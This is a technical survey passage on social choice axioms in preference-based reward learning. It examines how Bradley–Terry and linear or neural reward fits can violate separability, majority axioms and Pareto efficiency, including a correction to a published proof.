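Separability requires that if two datasets each yield an estimate that ranks a above c, the estimate from the merged data does too. Noothigattu and colleagues show that this can fail, using two datasets in which a beats c by 6 to 4. The table gives the fitted rewards, with a's reward set to zero. They calculated the Thurstone–Mosteller values, and the Bradley–Terry values come from solving the same problem with the logistic curve.

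| Data | Other comparisons | Thurstone–Mosteller | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | c beats b 100 to 1 | b = −2.58, c = −0.25 | b = −5.01, c = −0.41 |
| Second dataset | b beats a 100 to 1 | b = 2.33, c = −0.25 | b = 4.61, c = −0.41 |
| Merged | both of the above | b = 0.99, c = 1.97 | b = 1.95, c = 3.90 |

Each dataset has only two pairs, so the model can match both win rates exactly and put a slightly above c. In the merged data, c nearly always beats b and b nearly always beats a. Ranking a above c would contradict one of these lopsided results, and a's 12 to 8 record against c is too weak to justify that. The fit therefore ranks them c, b, a. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this behavior sensible and proved that a similar example exists for every F that is strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable.

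This does not conflict with the merging argument about voting rules, in which a maximum likelihood estimator must keep any answer that two groups share. In a random utility model the answer is the whole set of rewards, so if both datasets gave identical rewards, merging them would preserve those rewards. Here, the datasets agree on the order of a and c but disagree completely about b.

How often separability fails depends on the model and on which pairs annotators compare. In simulations with three responses and equally many comparisons of every pair, Thurstone–Mosteller failed separability for about 1.5% of pairs of datasets. Bradley–Terry cannot fail in that setting, where it ranks responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score in the merged dataset is a weighted average of its scores in the two original datasets, so a response that leads in both also leads in the merged one. The Bradley–Terry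 failure in the table depends on unequal comparison counts.

Separability also has a drawback when the counts are unequal. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (Csató, 2015) examines six ways of ranking from paired comparisons. Only the simplest, which subtracts each competitor's losses from its wins, satisfies the axiom in general. Together with two basic conditions, separability implies that results between other competitors cannot affect the order of a given pair. A rule that satisfies all three therefore can't give extra credit for beating strong opponents, which is a serious defect when some responses have faced harder competition than others. Two of the other methods satisfy a weaker version of separability, which applies only when both datasets compare the same pairs equally often.

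### Choosing a loss function by its axioms

Noothigattu and colleagues describe monotonicity as an incentive to participate, because an annotator who prefers a to b knows that reporting it can't hurt a or help b. Monotonicity doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. In the earlier example of 23 voters, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks C first and B second. If two of the nine voters who rank the candidates B, C, A submitted B, A, C instead, C would drop from 25 Borda points to 23, and their favorite, B, would come first with 24.

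Strategyproofness, the requirement that nobody can gain by lying, was central to an earlier study of loss functions. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, examined conference reviewing, in which each reviewer scores papers on criteria such as originality and then gives an overall recommendation. Reviewers weigh the criteria differently. The authors proposed learning one function f that maps criteria scores to recommendations, never lowers the recommendation when a criterion score rises, and minimizes

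{ Σ over reviewers [ Σ over papers |recommendation − f(criteria scores)|^p ]^(q/p) }^(1/q).

The exponent p determines how one reviewer's errors on different papers combine, and q determines how the reviewers' totals combine. With no correct recommendations to test against, the authors chose the exponents using three axioms:

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, f returns it.
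- Efficiency: if one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are each at least as high as another's, f ranks it at least as high.
- Strategyproofness: no reviewer can bring the result closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

They proved that only p = q = 1 satisfies all three, assuming that every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers agree on the criteria scores. In that case, f with p = q = 1 returns the median recommendation. With q above 1, a reviewer can gain by exaggerating. If two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, f returns 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise this to 1 by reporting 2.

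Efficiency can fail when p = 2 and q = 1. Suppose three reviewers give two papers the recommendations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and neither paper is better on every criterion. The first paper's sorted recommendations, 2, 0, 0, are at least as high as the second's, 1, 0, 0, so efficiency requires the first paper to score at least as high. But minimizing the loss, which is the sum of straight-line distances to the three points, gives the first paper 0.25 and the second 0.30. Each reviewer pulls the result with equal force, however far away they are. Raising the first reviewer's recommendation for the first paper from 1 to 2 therefore mainly changes the direction of the pull, so that it lowers the second paper's score less.

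The p = q = 1 method, applied to 9,197 reviews from a 2017 AI conference, selected papers that overlapped by 79.2% with those accepted.

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2023), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, dispute the conclusion that p = q = 1 is the best choice. The median gives 8 both to a paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 and to one with 8, 8, 9 and 8. They propose that when two papers' recommendations are sorted and compared in order, a paper with some higher and none lower should receive a strictly higher result. Any equal exponents above 1 satisfy both this requirement and consensus. But Barceló, Duarte and colleagues proved that no continuous method can satisfy both and be strategyproof. Averaging, which corresponds to p = q = 2, is not strategyproof. If one reviewer thinks a paper deserves 5 and another gives it 6, honest reports produce 5.5, but the first reviewer can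 get 5 by reporting 4.

They also object to the assumption that reviewers agree on the criteria scores. Without it, all three original axioms fail for every finite choice of p and q. Versions of consensus and efficiency that account for the criteria scores still hold for p = q = 1, but strategyproofness does not. The result can also jump when a reviewer changes a criterion score by an arbitrarily small amount, because that can remove a constraint linking the recommendations for two papers. Barceló and colleagues note that the organizers of another AI conference, AAAI 2022, reportedly used the method to identify reviews that weighed the criteria unusually.

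## Majority axioms and why the Bradley–Terry fit breaks them

Annotators are seldom unanimous, so Pareto efficiency settles few comparisons. Majority axioms apply more widely because they only need one side to outnumber the other. The Bradley–Terry fit violates the three most common ones, even when rewards are unrestricted and every pair is compared equally often. Voting theorists have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether violating majority axioms is a fault.

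### Three majority axioms

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, define the axioms as follows:

- Majority consistency: if more than half the annotators rank a response first, the rule ranks it first.
- Condorcet consistency: if some response beats each of the others by a majority (a Condorcet winner), the rule ranks it first.
- Pairwise majority consistency (PMC): if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

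At most one ranking can agree with every majority, because the majorities fix the order of each pair. For restricted reward classes, Ge and colleagues apply PMC only when some reward in the class produces that ranking.

A response that more than half the annotators rank first wins all its pairwise contests, so it is a Condorcet winner. Condorcet consistency therefore implies majority consistency. Neither implies PMC, because a rule can put the right response first and still misorder the rest. PMC doesn't imply either of them. If everyone ranks response a first but the majorities among b, c and d form a cycle, no ranking agrees with every majority, so PMC allows a rule to rank a last.

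None of the axioms applies when a cycle includes the leading responses. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses a, b, c, a third rank them b, c, a, and a third rank them c, a, b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a, so every ranking contradicts a two-thirds majority. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that in practice, chance variation in training would leave one response slightly ahead, and the model would then favor it for no good reason. They propose maximal lotteries, a voting rule that returns a probability distribution. Here it gives each response a probability of one third.

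The earlier profile of 23 voters also contains a cycle, so the fit did not break any majority axiom by ranking C first. Cycles may be common in long lists of responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, with only three annotators.

### A majority winner that comes second

Five annotators are enough to make the Bradley–Terry fit violate all three axioms. Suppose three annotators rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. (Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a vote on colors, with blue, red and green for a, b and c.) A majority ranks a first, and a beats both b and c by 3 to 2. All five annotators prefer b to c, so the majority ranking is a, b, c.

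The fit ranks responses by their total win shares, which are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for a, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for b and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for c. Solving the Bradley–Terry equations with a's reward set to zero gives rewards of 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c, so the fit ranks b first, a second and c third.

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Probability in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
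| b over c | 100% | 82% |

If a and b have equal rewards, the best reward for c is 1.39 lower, which gives a and b each an 80% chance of beating c. The model then predicts 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 wins for each. The actual totals are 1.2 for a and 1.4 for b, so raising b's reward and lowering a's reduces the loss, which puts b ahead. These totals count a 60% win as 0.6 and b's unanimous win over c as 1, with nothing extra for winning a majority.

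With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the trained model answers b about 95% of the time.

The result depends on c, which nobody ranks first. If annotators had compared only a and b, a would lead by log(3/2), or about 0.41. Adding c reverses the order, which again violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Much larger majorities can lose in the same way. Suppose a share p of the annotators rank a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. With m responses, a's total is p(m − 1) and b's is (m − 1) − p, so a comes first only if p exceeds (m − 1)/m. That threshold is 67% for three responses and 89% for nine, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once.

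### Strong preferences against slim majorities

In Noothigattu and colleagues' 2020 counterexample to PMC, a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is again a, b, c, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts b first, with rewards of 0 for a, 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c. The Thurstone–Mosteller model also puts b first.

Noothigattu and colleagues explain the failure through monotonicity. If b had beaten c only once, the fit would rank a first. Each further win over c raises b relative to a. Under Bradley–Terry, a and b tie when b has four wins over c, and b leads from the fifth win on. The model can't match every result at once, so it fits the strong preference for b over c and reverses the slim majority for a over b. They proved that such examples exist under the same conditions on F as the failures of separability. They don't regard the behavior as pathological,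 and they consider PMC less universally desirable than Pareto efficiency and monotonicity.

The example uses five comparisons for two of the pairs and eleven for the third, and Ge and colleagues wrote that the 2020 result depends strongly on such differences. But the violation remains if every pair counts equally, because response b then has a total win share of 0.4 + 10/11, or about 1.31, against 1.2 for a.

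To estimate how often PMC fails, Noothigattu and colleagues considered three responses with a consistent majority ranking and drew each majority's size at random between 50% and 100%. Thurstone–Mosteller violated PMC in 17.8% of cases and Bradley–Terry in 16.6%. The Borda theorem gives an exact Bradley–Terry figure of one in six. The Condorcet winner loses first place in half of these violations, and in the other half only the other two responses swap places. These figures measure the share of possible datasets that produce a violation, and real annotators' preferences need not be spread evenly over those datasets.

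With equal counts, the fit never ranks a Condorcet winner below a response that loses to all the others. The Condorcet winner wins more than half of its comparisons with each other response, so its Borda score is above 1/2, while a response that loses every contest scores below 1/2. According to *Selecting a voting method* (Saari, 2022), no other rule that awards points by ballot position guarantees this ranking.

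### Majority choice or compromise

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and always responds to added support, so that any added support breaks a tie. The Bradley–Terry fit agrees with the majority when there are two responses, but it can disagree when there are three or more.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should return alternative a in the five-annotator profile because most people prefer it. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, argues more generally that majority rule lets as many people as possible get their way, and that Kemeny's rule extends this to several alternatives. In the profile, Kemeny's rule returns the order a, b, c, which agrees with 11 of the 15 pairwise judgments. The Borda order, b, a, c, agrees with 10.

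Borda's defenders care more about how high everyone ranks each response. Choosing b gives two annotators their first choice and three their second, while choosing a gives three their first choice and two their last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable responses, which lowers the rank of polarizing ones. They note the usual criticism that it can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A developer may want a chatbot to give a broadly acceptable answer to a political question, but when a user asks for a poem, such a response may be the least interesting option.

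The case for compromise is easier to accept when the majority is narrow. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates. C is the Condorcet winner but beats B by only 11 to 10. Both beat A by 13 to 8, while B beats D by 21 to 0 and C beats D by 14 to 7. Borda therefore elects B, which would also be the Condorcet winner if one voter who prefers C to B switched.

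Saari objects that voting on each pair separately discards information about the other candidates. In his example, ten voters rank six candidates A, B, C, D, E, F, ten rank them B, C, D, E, F, A and ten rank them C, D, E, F, A, B. F can win a series of knockout votes in which D beats E, C beats D, B beats C, A beats B, and finally F beats A by 20 to 10. Yet every voter prefers C, D and E to F. The Borda count puts C first and F last.

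This is a good reason to avoid knockout votes, but not a reason to reject the majority axioms. A, B and C form a cycle, so the axioms don't apply, and Kemeny's rule places F fifth. Risse likewise argues that some of Saari's objections work against a simple chain of pairwise votes but not against Kemeny's rule. He concludes that neither side has an argument that should convert the other, because Borda and Kemeny each maximize something worth maximizing. Some people will therefore lose under one reasonable rule who would have won under another. In preference training, a PMC violation shows that the developer has chosen compromise over majority rule, perhaps unknowingly, since the choice is built into the loss function. The violation alone doesn't show that the fitted reward is wrong. Developers could choose majority rule instead by replacing individual votes with majority labels before training.

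### What comparisons reveal about intensity

Another argument for Borda is that it takes some account of how strongly people feel. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, uses a profile with the same structure as the five-annotator one, with groups of 55% and 45%. He argues that c's position matters even though c has no chance of winning. An annotator who ranks b, c, a puts c between b and a, which suggests a wider gap between those two than if the annotator had ranked a, b, c, with nothing between them.

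For example, suppose each annotator's utilities for the three responses are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, the highest of the three is 3/4, the middle one 1/2 and the lowest 1/4. The three annotators who prefer a to b then favor it by an expected 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total. The two who prefer b to a favor it by an expected 1/2 each, or 1 in total, so b has the higher expected utility. If those two ranked the responses b, a, c instead, their total would fall to 1/2 and a would have the higher expected utility. Borda's choice would also switch from b to a.

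Maskin therefore weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives. In his version, the order of a and b may also depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them. He proved that Borda is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition and several others that nearly all standard rules meet. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups.

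The inference about intensity requires that an observer have no reason to treat any of the responses differently before seeing the rankings. This is doubtful for responses sampled from a language model. If c is a paraphrase of a, its place between b and a is almost no evidence of how much anyone prefers b to a. The inference is also about averages, and a particular majority may feel more strongly than its rankings suggest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this among Borda's weaknesses: the rule can give too little weight to an intense majority preference when another option is widely acceptable as a second choice.

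Win rates alone can't settle such cases. Suppose everyone's reward for a is 0.41 higher than their reward for b. If they answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, a wins 60% of comparisons. Now suppose three quarters of the population favor a by 1.39 and the remaining quarter favor b by 10. Response a still wins 60%, but the average reward is 1.46 higher for b. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises for any nonlinear F, even with unlimited data.

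Collecting more comparisons from each annotator would help. Under some assumptions about how rewards depend on features of the responses, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population, but one is not.

Halpern and colleagues also report a worst-case result by Gölz and colleagues, who assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model. A parameter η measures how reliably annotators choose the response with the higher reward. When η is large, the best achievable average reward can be at least about η times the average reward from always giving the Borda winner. No rule that uses only one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, but some rules achieve that figure. Borda's sensitivity to intensity is therefore an advantage on average, under Maskin's symmetry assumption, but not in the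 worst case.

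## Linear rewards can overrule a unanimous preference

The unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit can overrule a majority but never a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee can fail when rewards must be linear in fixed features of the response. Their theorem covers nearly every convex loss, including the Bradley–Terry loss, and holds even when the developer knows every annotator's complete ranking.

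Halpern and colleagues don't expect unanimity to be common. They think the axiom is worth studying because a unanimous preference is the strongest evidence of consensus annotators can give, and every standard voting rule respects it.

### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues call their setting linear social choice. Each response a has a feature vector x(a), which is a list of d numbers. A parameter vector θ, also of length d, gives the response the reward

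r(a) = θ · x(a) = θ₁x₁(a) + … + θ_d x_d(a).

Each annotator has a personal θ that the developer can't see, and ranks the responses by the rewards this θ produces. The aggregation rule takes these rankings and returns one linear reward. This setting is favorable to the developer, because the learned reward could reproduce any single annotator's ranking exactly.

The linear model matches one common way of building a reward model. A language model converts a text into a long vector, called an embedding, and its final layer uses the embedding to predict the next word. A developer can replace that layer with a reward head, which multiplies the embedding by θ to get a single number. If the developer freezes the rest of the network and trains only the head, the reward is linear in the embedding. Developers often train the embedding too, so Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient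 special case.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the model is more realistic when the voters are written principles. According to the linear representation hypothesis, some high-level concepts correspond roughly to directions in a model's embedding space, so "less toxic" might be one of them. Unanimity is also more likely among a few principles than among a large group of people.

### Most rankings may be unavailable

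A parameter vector θ ranks a above b when θ · (x(a) − x(b)) is positive. The vectors that score a and b equally form a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to x(a) − x(b), which is a line in two dimensions. Each pair of responses contributes one hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the parameter space into regions. All vectors inside a region produce the same ranking, and a ranking is feasible only if it corresponds to one of these regions.

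Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a minimal example with three responses that have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive θ ranks the responses from highest feature value to lowest, and a negative θ reverses that order, so only two of the six possible rankings are feasible.

Cover, in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, found the exact number of feasible rankings when the feature vectors have no special alignment. For m responses in d dimensions, the number is

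Q(m, d) = Q(m − 1, d) + (m − 1) · Q(m − 1, d − 1),

starting from Q = 2 when there are two responses or one dimension. For ten responses, the formula gives these results:

| Dimensions | Feasible rankings of ten responses | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 9 or more | 3,628,800 | 100% |

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) applies the same count to language models, which also rank the tokens in their vocabulary linearly. It proves that when there are at least twice as many items as dimensions, the share of rankings that are feasible shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

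Embeddings typically have thousands of dimensions, so a linear head can usually produce any ranking of nine responses to one prompt. The linear restriction matters because the same θ must score the responses to every prompt. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, ranked more than 130,000 responses in total.

Sometimes the majority ranking is infeasible. Ge and colleagues give an example in three dimensions, with six responses at distance 1 from the origin, one in each direction along each axis, and a seventh response s at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Three annotators each care mainly about a different axis. Each ranks the positive response on that axis first and s second, so s beats every other response by at least 2 to 1. Yet no linear reward can put s first, because its reward is at most three quarters of the largest absolute value among the entries of θ, and one of the other six responses has a reward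 equal to that value. This is why their version of PMC applies only when the majority ranking is feasible.

### The theorem

Let ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) be the penalty that a loss-based rule adds for every annotator who prefers a to b, where ℓ is a nonnegative function. If no θ minimizes the total penalty, the rule may return any ranking whose total can come arbitrarily close to the lower limit. Ge and colleagues proved that the rule fails both Pareto efficiency and PMC whenever ℓ meets two conditions:

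- ℓ(x) is below ℓ(0) for some x, so the penalty can fall below its value at a tie.
- ℓ is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

The Bradley–Terry loss log(1 + e^x), the exponential loss e^x, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + x) all meet both conditions. The first condition excludes losses such as max(0, x), which the rule can minimize by setting θ to zero and tying all the responses.

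The theorem doesn't cover a penalty of 1 for every annotator whose preference the reward contradicts, because that penalty is not convex. Minimizing it gives a linear version of Kemeny's rule. The ordinary Kemeny rule satisfies both PMC and Pareto efficiency. Ge and colleagues showed that the linear version satisfies PMC but still fails Pareto efficiency, so giving up convexity is not enough to restore Pareto efficiency.

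The theorem assumes that every annotator ranks all the responses, whereas real annotators compare only a few. Ge and colleagues note that this assumption makes the negative result stronger, because missing data can't explain the failure.

### A worked example

Suppose three responses have the feature vectors a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Three quarters of the annotators rank them a, b, c, and the rest rank them c, b, a.

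The reward of c is always zero, and a suitable θ can give a and b any rewards at all. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore solves the same equations as in the unrestricted case. By symmetry, b's reward is half of a's, and a's reward satisfies

σ(r(a)/2) + σ(r(a)) = 2 × 0.75.

The solution is r(a) ≈ 1.51 and r(b) ≈ 0.76, which corresponds to θ ≈ (0.756, 0).

Now add a near-copy of each response. For a small positive number ε, let a′ = a + (−ε, 0), b′ = b + (−ε, 0) and c′ = c + (−ε, 2ε). Suppose the majority annotators have the parameter vector (1, 1) and the minority (−1, 0). The table shows the reward each type of annotator gives to each response, and the rewards under θ = (0.756, 0).

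| Response | Features | Majority, (1, 1) | Minority, (−1, 0) | Fit before copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 1.51 |
| a′ | (2 − ε, 1) | 3 − ε | −2 + ε | 1.51 − 0.76ε |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.76 |
| b′ | (1 − ε, 1) | 2 − ε | −1 + ε | 0.76 − 0.76ε |
| c′ | (−ε, 2ε) | ε | ε | −0.76ε |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both types prefer c′ to c, but the fitted reward puts c′ below c.

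The copies also affect the fit, so it has to be recalculated with all six responses. With ε = 0.01, the new optimum is about (0.74, 0.02), which gives c′ a reward of −0.007. The model predicts that c′ would win 49.8% of comparisons with c, although every annotator prefers c′. This violates Pareto efficiency. It also violates PMC, because the majority ranking is a, a′, b, b′, c′, c and the fit swaps the last two.

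The majority's own vector, (1, 1), produces the correct ranking, so infeasibility doesn't explain the mistake. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit to the same profile would also return this ranking, because it orders responses by their average number of wins. In the order of the table, the six responses win an average of 3.75, 3.25, 2.75, 2.25, 2 and 1 of their five comparisons. Linear rewards don't allow the swap that guarantees the unrestricted fit's Pareto efficiency, because raising c′ above c requires changing θ, which also changes the rewards of a and b.

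Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated this example using noisy comparisons, with ε = 0.01 and a 60% majority. The linear Bradley–Terry fit violated the axioms in a larger share of runs as the amount of data grew, because more data brings the estimate closer to an optimum that itself has the wrong order. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the fit violated both axioms in all 30 runs.

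### Why the loss sacrifices the unanimous pair

If all the annotators agreed about everything, the developer could push every penalty toward zero by making θ larger, and the fit would respect every preference. Because they disagree, θ can't grow without limit. As a's lead over b grows, so do the penalties from the quarter of annotators who prefer b, which makes the best lead finite. The disputed pairs lie along the directions (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1), which together limit the size of θ in every direction.

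Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget. Comparisons that point in a common direction, or that involve responses with very different features, have more influence over how the loss uses the budget. The unanimous pair in the example has little influence because c′ and c are almost identical. With ε = 0.01, raising c′ to the level of c would reduce that pair's penalty by about 0.0035 per annotator but increase the other penalties by about 0.02, so the loss is lower when the fit ranks the unanimous pair incorrectly.

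A limit on the length of θ can cause a violation even with a single annotator. In a version of Hollender and Kraiczy's example, the annotator's parameter vector is (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator ranks them a, c, b. If θ must have length 1, the Bradley–Terry optimum is about (1.00, 0.06), which gives c a reward of −0.09 and ranks it below b. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in the first feature, so the fit puts nearly all of θ's length on that feature. Weight decay, a standard training technique that penalizes large parameters, limits θ in a similar way.

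The fitted θ in the six-response example isn't a compromise between the two types of annotator. Any mixture of (1, 1) and (−1, 0) with positive weights would rank c′ above c, because both vectors do. If the developer knew the annotators' actual reward functions, averaging them with any positive weights would therefore satisfy Pareto efficiency. Minimizing the loss can produce a reward that is not such a mixture, because the loss depends only on the annotators' rankings and one vector is fitted to all of them.

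In this example, the violation occurs only when c and c′ are nearly identical. The fit narrowly ranks c above c′ at ε = 0.1 and ranks them correctly at ε = 0.2. The gap between c and c′ can be much larger when there are more disputed comparisons. Suppose there are 1,000 almost identical versions each of a, b and c, plus a single response c′ at (−1, 2). Both types of annotator now give c′ a reward one unit higher than c's. The optimum is about (0.745, 0.021), which gives c′ a reward of −0.70 and ranks it last. With β = 0.1, training on this reward would lower the odds of c′ against any one version of c about a thousandfold.

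### How the general proof works

The proof for other losses also starts with the three responses a, b and c. Let p be the share of annotators who rank them a, b, c. The loss is then

g(r(a) − r(b)) + g(r(a)) + g(r(b)), where g(x) = p · ℓ(−x) + (1 − p) · ℓ(x).

**The best fit separates a from b.** Because g is convex, setting r(b) to half of r(a) is always among the best choices, so an optimal r(a) minimizes h(x) = 2g(x/2) + g(x). Ge and colleagues show that, for a suitable p above 1/2, there is a number w at which g is already rising but h is still falling, so r(a) must be greater than w. If r(b) were also greater than w, lowering both rewards by the same small amount would preserve the gap between them and reduce the other two terms. So r(b) is at most w, and a's reward exceeds b's at every optimum. For Bradley–Terry with p = 0.75, g starts rising at 1.10 and h stops falling at 1.51, so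 any w between those values works.

Given the features of a and b, the parameters are θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a). At every optimum, θ₁ is therefore above some positive number A, and θ₂ is below some number B.

**Exact copies don't change the optimum.** When ε = 0, each response is identical to its copy. Each of the three original comparisons appears four times, and comparing a response with its copy adds the constant ℓ(0). The new loss is four times the old one plus 3ℓ(0), so the same parameters minimize it.

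**The copy of c is shifted in a direction that has negative reward at the optimum.** Let c′ = c + (−ε, δε) for some positive δ. The reward of c′ is ε(−θ₁ + δθ₂), and the reward of c is zero. If δB < A, c′ ranks below c under every optimum from the previous step.

For small enough ε, c′ still ranks below c. The loss changes continuously with ε, and disagreement keeps the best θ within a bounded region, so Berge's maximum theorem implies that the optimum can't jump as ε moves away from zero. If every annotator prefers c′ to c, the rule therefore fails Pareto efficiency. It also fails PMC, because the majority's ranking is feasible and puts c′ above c.

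This argument covers losses that fall when the reward agrees with the annotator. A strictly convex loss could instead be lowest when the reward contradicts the annotator, and then one annotator and two responses are enough for a violation.

The counterexample works with fewer than six responses because, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, copying one response is enough. If only c has a copy, the Bradley–Terry optimum for very small ε is about (0.58, 0.24), and c′ = (−ε, 2ε) still scores about 0.09ε below c. Under Bradley–Terry, three responses can produce a violation only if they lie on one line. Otherwise, a linear reward can give them any scores, just as an unrestricted reward can. By the same reasoning, a violation in higher dimensions requires at least two more responses than dimensions, unless the features are specially aligned.

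### An error in the published proof

The last step requires every annotator to prefer c′ to c, but the published proof contains a mistake. Ge and colleagues choose a δ between 0 and 1 and assign the majority annotators the vector (1, 1). Those annotators give c′ a reward of −ε + δε = −(1 − δ)ε, which is negative, so they prefer c. A footnote gives this reward with the wrong sign. The preference for c′ is not unanimous, so the example as written doesn't show a violation of Pareto efficiency.

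Giving the majority annotators the vector (1, t) instead, with t greater than 1/δ, repairs the proof. Their reward for c′ is then ε(δt − 1), which is positive. For example, with δ = 1/2 and t = 3, the rewards are 5 for a, 5 − ε for a′, 4 for b, 4 − ε for b′, ε/2 for c′ and 0 for c, which gives the ranking the proof requires. The rest of the proof is unaffected because the loss depends on the annotators' rankings and the responses' features, not on the vectors that produce those rankings.

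Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof uses an incorrect value of θ and that the theorem holds once this is corrected. Rawat keeps the vector (1, 1) and uses δ = 2, because unanimity requires δ to be greater than 1. This works for Bradley–Terry, where θ₂ is zero at the starting optimum and any δ gives c′ a negative reward. For other losses, θ₂ may be positive and the proof may need a small δ, so changing the annotators' vector is the more general fix.

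## Whether richer reward models or better data restore Pareto efficiency

Hollender and Kraiczy studied two ways to restore Pareto efficiency while still training a reward by minimizing a loss: replacing the linear reward with a more flexible function, and changing the comparisons. They proved that polynomial rewards and small neural networks can still contradict a unanimous preference, but that linear rewards agree with every unanimous preference if the comparisons are spread evenly enough.

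In the one-annotator example from the previous section, Pareto efficiency fails because θ's length is limited and nearly all of the allowed length goes to fitting the two large comparisons. A richer reward model might loosen that limit, and better data might change how much of the length goes to each comparison.

### Polynomial rewards

For every degree d, Hollender and Kraiczy constructed a set of responses on which the best polynomial reward of degree at most d violates both Pareto efficiency and PMC. The theorem assumes that the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, and the Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions. The construction uses only two features and three annotators, two of whom rank the responses by the first feature, x, and one by the second, y.

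The construction starts with a response s = (0, 0) and a near-copy s′ = (δ, δ), where δ is a small positive number. Everyone prefers s′ to s because both its features are larger. The remaining d(d + 1) responses each have a larger x and a smaller y than the one before, so the annotators disagree about every other pair.

Hollender and Kraiczy start with s and s′ at the same point and find the unrestricted rewards that minimize the loss. They place the remaining responses so that p(x, y) = −x − y gives each one exactly its optimal reward, so no reward function can fit better than p. But once s′ moves to (δ, δ), p gives it a reward of −2δ, which is below the reward of s.

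The positions of the other responses prevent even a flexible polynomial from matching the optimal rewards and still rising from s to s′. These responses lie on d parallel lines, with d + 1 on each. If another polynomial of degree d gave the same rewards as p, the difference between the two would be zero at every response. A polynomial of degree d with d + 1 zeros on a line is zero along the whole line, so the difference must be a constant times the product of the d lines' equations. The difference is also zero at s, which lies on none of the lines, so the constant is zero. Therefore p is the only optimum when s and s′ coincide, and the continuity argument from the linear proof keeps the optimum close to p when δ is small.

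The counterexample to Pareto efficiency uses 8 responses for quadratic rewards and 112 for polynomials of degree 10. Raising the degree can restore Pareto efficiency in a particular example. Cubics can assign any rewards to the 8 responses, so a cubic Bradley–Terry fit would rank s′ above s, but there is a counterexample for cubics too, with a larger set of responses.

### Small neural networks

The other theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of d ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along at most d folds. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that for every width d of at least 2, Pareto efficiency can fail under some finite limit on the size of the parameters. The conditions on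 the loss are the same, and two features and three annotators are again enough for a failure.

The misleading reward has d parallel folds and a different slope in each of d strips. The folds of a competing network divide the plane into at most 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 regions. Each strip contains three times that many responses, no three of them in a straight line, so at least three responses in each strip must share a region. The rewards of those three determine the slope in that region, so any network that achieves the optimal rewards must have the misleading reward's slope somewhere in every strip. If the slopes are chosen suitably, producing all of them takes all d units, which leaves none to tilt the surface between the two near-copies. The construction uses 27 responses for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10.

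### What these theorems leave open

Both theorems assume that the reward class is fixed before the responses are chosen. A developer who enlarges the network as the data grow could eventually set the reward of each compared response independently, which would restore the unrestricted guarantee for those responses. Even a fixed class may be flexible enough. On an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a quadratic reward has about 8.4 million adjustable coefficients, so it can assign any rewards to that many responses unless their embeddings are specially aligned. Neither approach gives any guarantee for responses that nobody has compared.

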